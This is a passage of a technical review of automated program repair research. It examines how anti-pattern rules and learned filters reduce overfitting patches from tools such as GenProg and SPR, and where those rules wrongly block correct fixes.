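| gzip a1d3d4 | 3 | 3 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Python 69783 | 3 | 1 | 66.7% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 399 | 300 | 24.8% | 27 | 20 | 39 |

The three rejecting rules removed 86 patches, and reordering moved another 13 behind the correct patch, all for libtiff d13be72c. The rule about unusual numbers removed the most, which suggests that test-specific conditions are common among SPR's patches.

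Liu's headline result is that developers have 44.7% fewer patches to review. This is the average of nine percentages, one per bug, so removing two of three patches for one bug counts for more than removing 46 of 209 for another. Across all the patches, the reduction is 24.8%. Two bugs accounted for 310 of the 399 overfitting patches, and the rules removed only 50 of those 310. The average also includes the Python entry, where the rule against trivial conditions rejects the correct patch. Without that entry, the average is 42.0%.

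The choice of bugs also limits the result. Liu derived the rules from SPR's patches for this benchmark, so the experiment does not show how well they would work on programs outside it. Liu also left out the many bugs for which SPR can't produce a correct patch, reasoning that the rules can't bring a developer to a correct patch sooner if there isn't one. The thesis therefore does not measure how often the rules would stop SPR from returning a wrong patch for those bugs.

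Liu also compared SPR's first patch for each bug with and without the rules. With the rules, the first patch removed less functionality in five of the nine cases and about as much in the other four. Liu's example of an improvement is a change from `&& !(1)` to `&& !(a == 1)`. The new condition disables the code in fewer situations but may well be test-specific, so the rules can improve a patch by this measure and still leave it wrong.

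The rules made SPR 1.34 times as fast on average over the first thousand groups of patches for each bug. For two PHP bugs they slowed SPR down, in one case from just under two hours to almost four. Liu attributes the slowdown to the time spent checking many patches that break no rule. Reading every header file to collect its numbers probably takes up much of that time.

### A learned filter

Liu also tried to train a program to distinguish correct patches from overfitting ones. The program described each patch by 228 numbers. 225 were changes in the counts of different kinds of code elements, such as `if` conditions or loops. The other three were the number of lines added, the number of lines deleted, and the change in unusual sequences of code, as judged by a simple statistical language model.

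Liu trained four standard learning algorithms on 418 overfitting patches from GenProg and 234 correct patches, almost all written by developers. On 30 patches from SPR, the best algorithm caught 21 of the 22 overfitting patches but also rejected six of the eight correct ones. Liu concluded that the method was not practical.

This result is worse than the standard scores suggest. Precision, the share of rejected patches that were overfitting, was 77.8%, and the F-measure, which combines precision with the share of overfitting patches caught, was 85.7%. A filter that rejected all 30 patches would have had a precision of 73.3% and an F-measure of 84.6%.

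One cause, which Liu acknowledges, is that all the overfitting patches in the training data came from GenProg, which makes different edits from SPR. Most of the 228 numbers describing each patch also could not help to identify test-specific conditions, because they count code elements, and those counts are the same for `len == 7` and `len == 0`.

### Special cases and boundary cases

Programs often do need to treat one value differently, such as a zero divisor or an empty list. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Precise Condition Synthesis for Program Repair*, call these boundary cases, meaning inputs that the program's main logic doesn't cover and for which the program usually returns a value or reports an error directly. Their Java repair tool, ACS, deliberately copies the expected result from the failing test into the program behind a new condition, which Tan and colleagues describe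 as the worst case.

One of its repairs concerns a function that computes the least common multiple of two integers, which should never be negative. The function takes an absolute value at the end, but Java's smallest integer, −2³¹, has no positive counterpart, so its absolute value is still −2³¹. ACS repaired the function like this:

```java
  int lcm = Math.abs(mulAndCheck(a / gcd(a, b), b));
+ if (lcm == Integer.MIN_VALUE)
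+     throw new ArithmeticException();
  return lcm;
```

Only two tests cover this code. One uses the inputs 1 and 50 and expects 50, and the other uses −2³¹ and 1 and expects an error. The conditions `b == 1` and `lcm != 50` separate these tests as well as the correct condition does.

ACS accepts an inserted result only if the condition looks like a boundary. The condition must test whether a variable equals a constant, or it may test whether a variable lies above or below a constant if the inserted statement reports an error. This is a check of form, and `b == 1` passes it. ACS avoids that condition mainly by ranking the alternatives, using three kinds of evidence from outside the tests:

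- It prefers variables that the program computes late. Since `lcm` depends on `a` and `b`, ACS tries it first.
- If the function's documentation says when an error should occur, ACS considers only the variables mentioned there.
- It searches public code on GitHub for conditions on variables with similar names and types, and tries the most common comparisons first. In functions with "factorial" in their names, for instance, programmers often check for numbers below 21, because 20! is the largest factorial that fits in a 64-bit integer.

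ACS also never looks for a failing case of the form "variable does not equal constant", because developers are unlikely to have overlooked almost every possible value.

In the factorial example, Liu's rule about unusual numbers treats 21 as arbitrary if the faulty program never mentions it, whereas ACS can find a reason for the number in other people's code. On 224 Java bugs, ACS produced 23 patches, of which 18 were correct. A Java version of GenProg produced 27 patches for the same bugs, and 5 were correct. The tradeoff is that ACS offers no patch for about nine bugs in ten. Xiong and colleagues note that a ranking also applies to patches that no anti-pattern forbids, and test-specific conditions usually fall in this group.

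This evidence is indirect. A more direct way to tell a boundary case from a special case is to change the details of the failing test while still checking the same behavior. Withdrawing 80 from an account that holds 80 should succeed for the same reason as withdrawing 100 from 100, but the patch with `amount == 100` rejects it. The fbc patch fails in the same way if the destination string has eight characters. For the least common multiple, changing the second input from 1 to 2 still gives 2³¹, which is too large for the function to return. The condition on `lcm` catches this, but `b == 1` does not.

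Whoever chooses such variations has to know which details of a test are incidental and what the right answer is for each new input. For the libtiff bug, they have to know that the last strip of an image can be shorter than the others.

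## What the rules gained in the original experiments

Tan and colleagues tested their seven rules by running GenProg and SPR on the same bugs with and without them. For GenProg they used AE, a deterministic variant, so that differences between runs could not be due to chance. Runs had no time limit and ended when the tool found a patch or had tried every candidate.

The bugs came from two collections. One was the benchmark from which Tan and colleagues had derived the rules. They reproduced 42 bugs from GenProg's earlier experiment and 37 from SPR's, and the unmodified tools patched all of them. The other was *CoREBench*, which contains 70 regression errors (bugs introduced by a change to a working program) from the command-line utilities Coreutils, Findutils, Grep and Make. Tan and colleagues left out 21 of these for technical reasons, and GenProg and SPR each patched 34 of the remaining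 49.

In total, the experiments covered at least 86 bugs in 12 programs, although one program, fbc, yielded no results. They measured whether the patches were correct, whether they were in the right place, how many a developer would have to read, and how long the search took. The rules made little difference to correctness and a larger difference to the other three measures.

### Correctness

The table counts one patch per bug. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

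| | GenProg | GenProg with rules | SPR | SPR with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 3 | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| Overfitting patches | 73 | 70 | 59 | 57 |
| Bugs that lost their patch | – | 4 | – | 1 |
| Correct share of patches | 3.9% | 2.8% | 16.9% | 18.6% |

The rule against deletion cost GenProg a correct patch for a PHP bug, because the right fix deletes an `if` statement. SPR had previously patched a PHP bug by inserting a conditional `return` before an error message. The early-exit rule rejected that patch, and SPR went on to find the correct one.

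One patch lost and one gained are too few to show an effect in either direction. Across the two tools, 15 of 147 patches were correct without the rules and 15 of 142 with them, so the correct share rose from 10.2% to 10.6%. It rose only because five bugs no longer had a patch.

For one of those five, a libtiff bug, SPR had disabled a branch with a trivial condition. The right fix changes several statements, which SPR can't do in one patch, so returning no patch was its best possible result. Tan and colleagues report that on the older benchmark, the rules left a tool without any patch only when no valid patch existed. For almost all the other bugs with a wrong patch, the tools returned the same patch as before or another wrong one.

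### Location

The rules left 26 of GenProg's 76 patches and 42 of SPR's 71 unchanged. Tan and colleagues compared the remaining patches with the developers' fixes and recorded whether each patch changed the same line as the fix, or at least the same function.

| Position of the patch | GenProg | GenProg with rules | SPR | SPR with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct line | 1 | 15 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct function, wrong line | 15 | 12 | 14 | 8 |
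| Elsewhere | 34 | 19 | 13 | 10 |
| No patch | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 29 | 29 |

The number of GenProg patches in the correct function, including those on the correct line, rose from 16 to 27. For SPR it rose only from 16 to 18, so SPR's improvement was almost entirely in finding the correct line. The 19 GenProg patches and 10 SPR patches still in the wrong function did less damage than before, because each removed or skipped fewer lines of code than the patch it replaced.

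Tan and colleagues suggest that the rules help the search find the right place to edit because, when they reject every edit that passes the tests at one place, the search has to try another. This doesn't explain why the next place should be closer to the bug. One likely reason is that deleting code or returning early can hide a failure from many points in a program, while a less destructive edit usually has to be near the bug to affect the failure. Tan and colleagues think SPR improved less because its templates already resemble human fixes.

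Their main example is a crash in `find`, a program from Findutils that searches for files. A user can supply a pattern for the file names as an argument. After reading the pattern, the program runs this code, shown here with shorter names:

```c
  (*arg_ptr)++;      /* move to the next argument */
  rate = estimate_match_rate(argv[*arg_ptr]);
  return true;
```

The second line should estimate how often the pattern will match, but the first line has already moved past the pattern. If the pattern was the last argument, there is nothing left to read and the program crashes. The developers fixed this by moving the first line below the second.

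Without the rules, GenProg deleted the only `return` statement in `parse_noop`, a different function. The exit-node rule forbids this deletion. With the rules, GenProg produced this patch instead:

```c
  (*arg_ptr)++;
- rate = estimate_match_rate(argv[*arg_ptr]);
  return true;
```

This patch is still an incorrect deletion, which stops the crash by removing the estimate. None of the rules applies, because the deleted line is an ordinary assignment with other statements around it, and no later `if` uses its result. But this patch shows a developer the call that crashes, whereas the earlier patch pointed to an unrelated function.

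Tan and colleagues count this patch as on the correct line, although the developers moved the line above it. This is defensible, because swapping two neighbouring lines is the same as moving either one past the other, but it shows that a patch "on the correct line" can leave the faulty statement untouched.

### Number of patches

SPR compiles and tests candidates in batches, so one run can return several patches. On CoREBench it produced 87 patches without the rules and 54 with them, a reduction of 38%. The count fell from 21 to 12 for Coreutils, from 31 to 19 for Findutils, from 20 to 17 for Grep and from 15 to 6 for Make.

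With the rules in place, 33 patches disappeared and 54 remained, all of them wrong. SPR found no correct patch for any CoREBench bug, so this result cannot show whether the rules spare correct patches. It shows only that developers would have fewer wrong patches to read, about 1.6 per patched bug instead of 2.6.

That saving is greater than the tables above suggest, because they include only the best patch when SPR returned several for a bug. Tan and colleagues chose that patch mainly by how close it was to the developers' fix. A developer who has not yet fixed the bug can't compare patches this way and may have to read them all.

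### Search time

On average, the rules removed 40% of GenProg's candidate edits and 28% of SPR's. The reduction for GenProg was similar across programs, from 31% for Python to 47% for Findutils. For SPR it ranged from 9% for gmp, a mathematics library, to 61% for libtiff.

Tan and colleagues measured speedup by dividing the time a tool took without the rules by the time it took with them, using only bugs where both versions found the same patch. Both versions of GenProg correctly fixed one PHP bug by copying a conditional statement from elsewhere in the same file. This took 20.6 hours without the rules and 13.7 with them, a speedup of 1.5. The average speedup was 1.42 for GenProg and 1.69 for SPR.

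These are averages over programs, so a program with one bug counts as much as PHP with ten or more. Counting each bug equally would give about 1.6 for GenProg and 1.8 for SPR.

Removing more candidates did not always save more time. The rules removed 43% of GenProg's candidates for libtiff but made it only 1.13 times as fast, while for PHP they removed 37% and made it 2.08 times as fast. One likely reason is that PHP has over a hundred times as many tests, so testing probably takes up a larger share of the time.

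Tan and colleagues present the speedups as an answer to the worry that rules could make the search inefficient. But they timed only bugs for which the versions with and without rules end with the same patch, where a slowdown was least likely. The version with rules tests fewer candidates before reaching that patch, so it can hardly be slower. A slowdown is more likely on the other bugs, 50 for GenProg and 29 for SPR, but the paper gives no times for them. Liu's similar rules nearly doubled SPR's running time on one PHP bug.

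### Weak points in the design

About half of the bugs came from the benchmark whose patches had inspired the rules, and rules written to reject particular patches will reject them again. Tan and colleagues reply that they had studied only one patch per bug, while the repair space for such a bug can contain thousands of plausible patches. This figure comes from Long and Rinard, who examined 1,104 repair spaces and found that correct patches are rare in them. But the tools stop once they find a patch, so the unmodified tools probably returned many of the same patches that had inspired the rules, which weakens the reply.

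The CoREBench results are better evidence for the rules, since none of the rules came from its bugs. The rules changed GenProg's result for 24 of the 34 patched bugs in CoREBench (71%), compared with 26 of 42 (62%) in the older benchmark. They changed SPR's result for 17 of 34 (50%) in CoREBench and 12 of 37 (32%) in the older benchmark. The forbidden forms were thus at least as common in programs that Tan and colleagues had not studied when they wrote the rules.

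GenProg's improvement in locating bugs also carried over to CoREBench, as it found the correct line for seven more bugs in each collection. SPR found the correct line for two more bugs on CoREBench and six more on the older benchmark, so most of its improvement was on the programs the rules were based on.

The CoREBench results cannot be used to compare correctness because neither tool found a correct patch there, with or without the rules. Tan and colleagues suggest that its bugs are more complex than those in other benchmarks. *CoREBench* (Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2014) defines a bug's complexity as that of its simplest correct fix, so the suggestion can be checked. Its listed scores range from 0 to 377, with a median of 6, and 21 of the 70 bugs score 2 or less.

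The crash in `find` scores only 1, but GenProg could not fix it. Moving a line takes a deletion and an insertion, and AE makes only one edit per patch. For this bug at least, the obstacle was the tool's small repair space, which no rule can enlarge.

The two tools also ran against different tests for PHP and libtiff. SPR used the corrected test scripts from Qi and colleagues, while GenProg used the original ones, because, as Tan and colleagues explain, each set came with its tool. Each tool can still be compared fairly with and without the rules, but the tools can't be compared fairly with each other. GenProg may have improved more partly because its weaker tests let more destructive patches through. PHP and libtiff account for 35 of GenProg's 42 bugs from the older benchmark.

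Tan and colleagues argue that the stronger tests made little difference to finding the correct line. On PHP and libtiff together, the rules led SPR to the correct line for two more bugs and GenProg for four more. The researchers call these improvements similar, but the numbers are too small to show whether they are right.

The paper's strict standard of correctness could also hide an improvement, even though it applied equally to both versions of each tool. The rules moved many patches to the correct line, and some of these might be valid fixes in a different form. The paper gives no estimate of how many.

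### Wrong patches as hints

Tan and colleagues base their case for the rules more on patches being better hints for developers than on patches being correct. They did not test whether a wrong patch in the right place helps developers, but others have studied how people use generated patches.

In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao, Kim and colleagues asked 95 people to fix up to five real Java bugs. For each bug, participants saw either the name of the faulty method (a Java function) or one of two patches made by GenProg and PAR. Both patches passed the tests, but people in the earlier study by Kim and colleagues had ranked one higher. Participants who saw only the method name fixed the bug correctly in 48% of their submissions, compared with 71% for those who saw the higher-ranked patch and 33% for those who saw the lower-ranked one.

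The drop from 48% to 33% was not statistically significant once Tao and colleagues adjusted for the bug and the participant's experience (p = 0.09). Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun found a similar drop in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (2024), where they gave 40 students real Java bugs with different kinds of suggestions. The students fixed the bug in 15 of 40 attempts without a suggestion and in 8 of 40 with an overfitting patch, although this difference was also just short of significance (p = 0.06). With a correct generated patch, all but one attempt succeeded.

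The students also failed in different ways. Without a suggestion, 15 attempts ended with no patch and 6 with an overfitting patch, compared with 3 and 27 when the students were given an overfitting suggestion. Eladawy and colleagues had told them that passing all the tests did not prove a bug was fixed. Attempts took about as long with an overfitting suggestion (23.5 minutes on average) as without any suggestion (24.9 minutes).

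One result from Tao and colleagues suggests that the rules could make wrong patches more misleading. For one bug, the lower-ranked patch deleted the entire body of a loop, and participants who saw it did as well as those who saw only the method name. Tao and colleagues suspect that the crude deletion made participants distrust the patch. The rules remove such patches and often leave wrong ones that look more reasonable. The result comes from only one bug, so the effect may not be general.

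The rules often replace a wrong patch in an unrelated function with a wrong patch in the right one, but neither study compares these two kinds of patch. GenProg's second patch for `find` may well help a developer more than its first, though both studies suggest that the function's name alone could help more than either patch.

A correct patch may add little once a developer knows which line is faulty. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) told two groups of developers which line of a C program was faulty. One group also received five generated patches for that line, one of them correct, but did not produce more correct fixes than the other group. If the rules mainly help a tool locate faults, the tool could report the line it would change and withhold the patch.

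## When a forbidden edit is the right fix

The rules depend on the observation that correct patches almost never have the forbidden forms. Tan and colleagues noted two exceptions, but the rules kept GenProg from producing a correct patch for only one of them, the PHP bug.

### A correct deletion in PHP

The PHP function `substr_compare` compares one string with the part of another that starts at a given offset. The caller can limit the comparison to a number of characters, `len`. The developers fixed bug 309892-309910 (the label gives the versions of the code before and after the fix) by deleting an `if` statement. In this shortened version, `rest` is the number of characters left in the first string after the offset:

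```c
- if (len > rest) {
-     len = rest;
- }
  limit = len ? len : MAX(s2_len, rest);
```

Suppose the rest of the first string is "de", the second string is "def", and the caller sets a limit of 3. The old code lowered the limit to 2, so it compared "de" with "de" and found the strings equal. When the caller sets no limit, the last line uses the longer of the two lengths, so the comparison must already handle a string that ends early. The developers could therefore safely delete the `if`.

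GenProg deleted the same `if` statement. According to Qi and colleagues, this was the only PHP bug that GenProg, RSRepair and AE all fixed correctly. Kali, which only removes functionality, took 20 minutes to find an equivalent patch. The patch kept the `if` statement but added `&& !(1)` to the condition, so the code inside never runs.

The rules forbid both versions because GenProg's patch deletes a control statement and Kali's adds a trivial condition. A tool could also try to delete only the assignment inside the `if`, but another rule forbids this because the assignment is the only statement in its block. This overlap between rules helps stop wrong patches by blocking the obvious workarounds, but here it also blocks all the simple ways to make the right fix.

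With the rules in place, GenProg kept searching and returned a wrong patch, though Tan and colleagues do not show the patch itself. This outcome is likely whenever a rule rejects a correct patch. Long and Rinard found that a repair space typically contains at most one correct patch, so the search usually has no other correct patch to find, but the space may still contain many wrong ones.

### Losses that the experiment could not show

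Tan and colleagues argue that the rules are not too restrictive because no valid repair existed in the cases where the rules left a tool without any patch. The claim covers four libtiff bugs, three for GenProg and one for SPR, but they support it only for the SPR bug.

The statement does not cover the `substr_compare` bug, because GenProg returned a patch for it. The statement refers only to the older benchmark, so it also leaves out a Findutils bug for which GenProg no longer returned a patch.

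The experiment could not reveal every case in which a rule forbids a correct patch. Both tools stop at the first patch that passes the tests, so the unmodified tools never report a correct patch that comes later in the search, and forbidding it does not change the counts. This matters for SPR, whose first passing patch is often wrong even when its repair space contains a correct one.

Liu's experiment covered cases of this kind, and its similar rules kept the correct patch for every entry except the Python one.

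### Removing a feature on purpose

Python entry 69783-69784 concerns the handling of years with two digits. The old code could read 68 as 2068 and 69 as 1969. The developers decided to accept only four-digit years and deleted the code that guessed the century. SPR's correct patch disables the conversion instead:

```c
- if (acceptval) {
+ if (acceptval && !(1)) {
      /* turn a two-digit year into one from 1969 to 2068 */
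  }
```

Liu's rule against trivial conditions rejects this patch. Liu replies that the entry changes functionality and does not belong in a benchmark of bugs. That is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but the rules still have a problem, because a repair tool has only a program and a failing test, and neither shows whether the developers still want the feature. The same `!(1)` was wrong in the lighttpd patch shown earlier because the code it disabled was still needed.

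GenProg's correct patch for this Python entry deletes an `if` statement, which the control-statement rule forbids. Yet Tan and colleagues count one correct Python patch for GenProg both with and without the rules, and they record it as the same patch. It is almost certainly the patch for this entry, since Qi and colleagues found no other Python entry that GenProg or AE fixed correctly. Either the modified tool used a narrower rule than the published one, or the count is wrong.

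GenProg had only three correct patches in the experiment, and two of them delete an `if` statement. If the tool had applied the rule as published, it would probably have lost both. Three patches are too few to estimate a rate, but they show a weakness in the premise. Forbidden forms are rare among correct patches in general, most of which developers wrote, but they can be much more common among the correct patches that a crude tool can find.

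### Correct patches that look different from the developers' fix

A tool may also need a forbidden form to fix a bug that the developers fixed without deleting anything. Kali did this for PHP bug 311346-311348, in code that joins text left in a buffer to new output. If the buffer was empty, the old code returned nothing and lost the new output. The developers changed that branch to return a copy of the output. Kali made the other branch run every time:

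```c
- if (buffer_len) {
+ if (buffer_len || 1) {
      /* return the buffered text followed by the new output */
  } else {
      /* return nothing */
  }
```

Joining an empty buffer to the new output gives just the new output, so Kali's patch and the developers' patch have the same effect. The trivial-condition rule would still reject Kali's patch. Checking the developers' patch for forbidden forms would not reveal this, because that patch contains none.

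Checking a rule only against developers' patches can miss correct patches that the rule would reject, because correct patches often differ from the developers' versions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?*, collected 177 correct patches that ten repair tools had produced for Java bugs. Of these, 45 (25.4%) differed in form from the developers' fix, although they behaved identically.

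### A correct patch that adds a `break`

Liu expected the early-exit rule to reject one correct patch, SPR's patch for PHP bug 308734-308761. It inserts a `break`, which exits a loop or `switch`, that runs only when a new condition is true.

The published definition does not mention `break`, but the pseudocode is less clear. It rejects any inserted "exit node" that is not last in its block, without specifying whether a `break` counts as one. Someone who implements the rule from the pseudocode could therefore reject the patch.

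The experiment suggests that Tan and colleagues did not. Liu reports that this patch was the first to pass, so it should be among SPR's 12 published correct patches. In the experiment, SPR also had 12 correct patches without the rules, eight of them for PHP. The rules changed only two of SPR's 17 PHP patches, and neither of the original two was on the same line as the developers' fix. Tan and colleagues counted a patch as correct only if it was nearly identical to the developers', so neither could have been one of the eight. All eight correct PHP patches therefore survived, almost certainly including the one with the `break`.

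### Removal patches for 1,918 failed builds

These cases all come from one benchmark. In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) looked for removals that pass the tests in a much larger set of programs. They ran jKali, a Java version of Kali, on builds from open-source projects. A build compiles a version of a program and runs its tests, and many projects do this automatically after each change.

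The researchers started with 4,105 builds that had failed because of a single test. When they ran the builds again, many passed every test, failed several tests or no longer compiled. Excluding these left 1,918 builds from 674 projects. They let jKali keep searching after its first passing patch so that it would find every removal it could make that passed the tests.

jKali found 129 passing patches for 52 builds, or 2.7% of the total. Kali had found plausible patches for about 26% of the entries in the C benchmark. Ginelli and colleagues suspect that the small, selected benchmarks in earlier studies made removal patches look more common than they are.

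jKali's success also depended on the kind of failure. It found a patch for 9 of 124 builds that crashed because the program used a missing object, since it can often remove the use. It found one for only 1 of 241 builds that crashed because the program called a method at the wrong time. Fixing such a bug usually means replacing the wrong call with a different one, which jKali cannot do by removing code.

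Only 2 of the 52 builds had a correct removal patch. The table shows why the patches for the other 50 passed.

| Reason | Builds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patch | 2 | the patch behaves as the developers' fix does |
| Weak test suite | 24 | the tests did not check the behaviour that the patch removed |
| Buggy test | 9 | the test itself expected the wrong result |
| Rottening test | 6 | the patch kept the failing check from running |
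| Flaky test | 11 | the test passes or fails by chance, whatever the patch does |

In one build with a weak test suite, jKali removed the line that attached headers to a web request. The test checked only the reply's status code, so it passed. In a build with a buggy test, the developers had changed the program to trim its output but had not updated the test. jKali removed the trimming, which satisfied the outdated test and undid the developers' change.

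A rottening test contains a check that runs only under some condition. One such test checked the "priority" field of a data record only if the record had that field. The check crashed, and jKali removed the line that added the field, so the check never ran. The early-exit rule is meant to prevent patches from skipping code in the program, but this patch skipped part of the test without adding an exit. It was also an ordinary deletion from a block with several statements, which none of the seven rules forbids.

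The rules would probably forbid one of the two correct patches and allow the other. The trivial-condition rule forbids the first, which makes a condition always false so that a method always returns nothing. This has the same effect as the developers' decision to reject the change that had introduced the method. The second patch deletes an assignment, as the developers did. The rules allow this unless the assignment is the only statement in its block, or a later `if` or an enclosing loop depends on the variable.

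### How often developers only delete code

Ginelli and colleagues identified the developers' fix for 33 of the 52 builds. In 19 cases the developers changed only the tests or their data. In eight they changed or added program code, and in six they removed code or reverted an earlier change.

Developers fixed six of the 33 builds (18%) by deletion. This probably overstates how often developers fix bugs that way in general, because the sample contains only builds for which some removal made the tests pass. jKali removed the right thing in only two of the six.

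Across the whole collection, the rate of correct removals is much lower, at 2 of 1,918 builds or about 0.1%. This probably understates the true rate, since jKali makes only one removal per patch and some developers' fixes remained unidentified. Ginelli and colleagues also cite a set of patches from 14 repair tools for Defects4J, a benchmark of Java bugs. It contains plausible removal patches for 12 bugs but correct ones for only one bug.

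Both studies suggest that a single removal is seldom the right fix, even when it passes the tests, though neither directly measures how often human fixes only delete code. On the builds that Ginelli and colleagues studied, banning all removals would have blocked correct patches for two builds and wrong ones for 50. The ratio would probably be worse for a project that is retiring old features.

### Wrong removal patches as evidence about the tests

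Ginelli and colleagues argue that even a wrong removal patch is worth showing to developers. If a program passes all its tests without a piece of code, then the code is unnecessary, the tests don't check it properly, or a test result depends on chance. In the builds where the patch was wrong, it exposed a problem with the tests, and a developer could respond by adding a check or correcting an expected value.

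Comparing several patches for the same build can help reveal that a test failed by chance. In one build of Dubbo, a Java framework for communication between programs, jKali produced one patch that made a condition always true and another that made it always false. Both patches passed, so the condition evidently had no effect on the test, and the original failure was probably due to chance. Ginelli and colleagues recommend running a failing test several times before accepting a removal patch, which would catch many such cases.

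They go too far when they conclude that problems in the test suite caused 33 of the 52 build failures, a count that adds the 24 builds with weak tests to the nine with buggy ones. A weak test suite explains why a wrong patch passes, but the program may still have a real bug that made the build fail. The 19 builds that developers fixed by changing the tests are better evidence of where the fault lay.

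Removal patches were also poor guides to the location of a bug. In 8 of the 14 builds where the developers had changed the program itself, the removal patches were in a completely different place from the developers' change. Qi and colleagues, however, had reported that Kali's patches often identify the exact lines to change.

Ginelli and colleagues also did not test whether developers can use the patches to diagnose problems in their tests. They often relied on the developers' eventual fix to work out why a patch had passed, and finding that fix took 3.5 hours per patch on average. A developer who receives a removal patch before fixing the bug does not have that fix to consult.

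If the argument is right, the rules discard useful evidence, because the tool rejects removals without testing whether they pass. The tool could instead test forbidden edits after its main search and list the passing ones separately, as warnings about the tests. This would use some of the time the rules save. For the `substr_compare` bug, the list would have included the correct fix.

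## Why wrong patches survive the rules

After a rule rejects a wrong patch, the search continues and may find another wrong one. The new patch may produce the same behaviour in a form that no rule covers. The search may also result in substitution, where it finds a different wrong patch that happens to pass the tests.

### One deletion in five forms

Deleting `return balance;` from the withdrawal function makes both tests pass and lets anyone overdraw the account. The table shows this deletion and four other edits with the same practical effect.

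| Form | Edit | Rule that forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed statement | delete `return balance;` | exit-node and single-statement rules |
| Always-false condition | `if (amount >= balance && !(1))` | trivial-condition rule |
| Early return | insert `return balance - amount;` as the first line | early-exit rule |
| Loop that never runs | `for (int i = 0; i < 0; i++) return balance;` | trivial-condition rule as written, but not as built |
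| Condition false only in practice | `if (amount >= balance && amount < 0)` | none |

The loop's counter starts at 0 and would have to be below 0 for the body to run, so the loop condition is always false. This fits the written definition of a trivial condition. But the version of SPR that Tan and colleagues modified applies the rule against trivial conditions only to conditions it builds to fill a blank. Their procedure for all other edits checks only for deletions and inserted exits, so it would not reject the loop.

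The condition `amount < 0` is nontrivial because C allows a negative amount, but it never holds at a bank where nobody withdraws a negative sum.

SPR produced a pair of such patches for the libtiff bug d13be72c, where a warning appeared for images with two strips. One patch added `&& !(1)` to the condition for the warning, which disabled it completely. Another patch, which Liu uses to illustrate the reordering rule, added `&& !(subifd == 0)`. The field `subifd` lists further images nested inside the file, and most TIFF files have none, so this patch disables the warning for nearly every image. But its condition depends on the file that a user opens, so analyzing the program alone cannot show that it is trivial.

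Neither GenProg nor SPR can generate all five forms. GenProg can delete the statement or copy the last line to the top. SPR can add `!(1)`, but its standard version cannot generate `amount < 0`. Some forms are missing from the results because the tools can't produce them. A more flexible tool would need more rules.

One extra test would reject all five edits. Withdrawing 500 from 100 should leave the balance at 100, and every edited version returns −400.

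### Why no program can recognize every trivial condition

The trivial-condition rule can be made stricter, but only up to a point. A program can recognize a constant such as `0` by reading it. It can check a condition that combines only true-or-false variables, such as `x || y || !y`, by trying every combination of values, although the number of combinations doubles with each variable. Once a condition can contain arbitrary arithmetic and function calls, no program can correctly decide in every case whether it is always true or always false.

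The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program P, whether P ever stops. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for trivial conditions. For any P, they could write a function `stopped_by(n)` that runs P for at most *n* steps and returns true if P has stopped by then. This function always finishes. The condition `stopped_by(n)` is false for every *n* if P never stops, but becomes true once *n* is large enough if P does stop. They could then use the checker to find out whether the condition is always false, and so whether P stops. This would contradict Turing's result, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

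The proof assumes numbers of unlimited size. An `int` in C usually has 2³² possible values, so a checker could in principle try them all, but two such variables already give about 18 quintillion pairs.

The loop-counter rule has the same problem. In practice, both rules need an approximation, and each approximation makes its own mistakes:

- A static analysis can reject a condition only when it can prove that the condition never changes. It then spares every useful condition but misses trivial ones that it can't prove.
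- A checker can look for fixed forms, as Liu's does. This is fast, but a condition such as `x != x` gets through because it is not on the list.
- A checker can watch the condition during the tests and reject it if its value never changes. In the withdrawal function, this would reject the right fix. The tests withdraw 30 from 100 and 100 from 100, so `amount > balance` is false in both.

The last case shows how little the tests reveal. On the inputs they contain, the right fix behaves exactly like a deletion.

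*Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* tries to avoid the undecidable checks by replacing the rules with statistical models. The training data were 6,223 patches from three Java repair tools, of which only 90 were correct. The most useful model used 21 instructions around each edit and reached a precision of 57%. This apparently means that 43% of the patches it labelled correct were wrong, since another model that labelled every patch incorrect had very low precision. That other model had the highest accuracy because nearly all the patches were incorrect.

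### GenProg without deletion

Five of the seven rules concern deletion, so a simpler policy would be to forbid deletion altogether. Tan and colleagues tested this with dGenProg, a version of GenProg with its deletion operator switched off. They compared it on CoREBench with the version that follows the seven rules.

Without deletion, dGenProg could only insert copied statements, but it still returned a patch that passed the tests for 30 of the 31 bugs in the comparison.

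All 30 patches were wrong by the paper's standard. GenProg with the rules found no correct patch in CoREBench, and 12 of the 30 were identical to its patches. A patch nearly identical to the developers' fix would have to change the same line, and none of the other 18 did.

The table shows where the patches were for the 19 bugs on which the two versions differed.

| Position of the patch | dGenProg | GenProg with the seven rules |
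|---|---|---|
| Correct line | 0 | 7 |
| Correct function, wrong line | 6 | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 12 | 6 |
| No patch | 1 | 0 |

dGenProg sometimes skipped many lines of code by inserting an early `return`. This can do more damage than the forbidden deletion would have done. Deleting a statement removes only that statement and anything nested inside it, while a `return` placed before it also skips the rest of the function. For five of the six bugs where the seven rules led to a patch outside the right function, that patch still removed or skipped less code than dGenProg's.

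The seven rules did better partly because they also cover early exits, and probably also because they are less strict about deletion. The patch found under them for the crash in `find` is a deletion on the correct line, which dGenProg could not have made. A blanket ban on deletion rules out such edits near the bug as well as destructive ones far from it.

When both versions returned the same patch, the one with the seven rules was on average 1.2 times as fast as dGenProg, but on Grep it was only 0.79 times as fast.

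Neither policy prevented substitution. GenProg with the seven rules returned a patch for all 31 bugs, and every one was wrong.

### How rare correct patches are

Substitution is so common because wrong patches greatly outnumber correct ones. Long and Rinard measured this for 69 bugs by building 16 versions of the repair space for each. The versions allowed edits to the 100 to 2,000 most suspicious statements, with or without richer conditions and richer replacement values.

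For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the 16 search spaces contained a correct patch. For 15 of the remaining 24, no space contained more than one correct patch, and the most found for any bug was four.

They then ran SPR and Prophet on those 24 bugs for up to 12 hours per space and let the tools continue past the first passing patch. The table gives the results for SPR's standard space, which covers 200 statements.

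| Programs | Bugs | Plausible patches found | Correct patches among them | Correct share |
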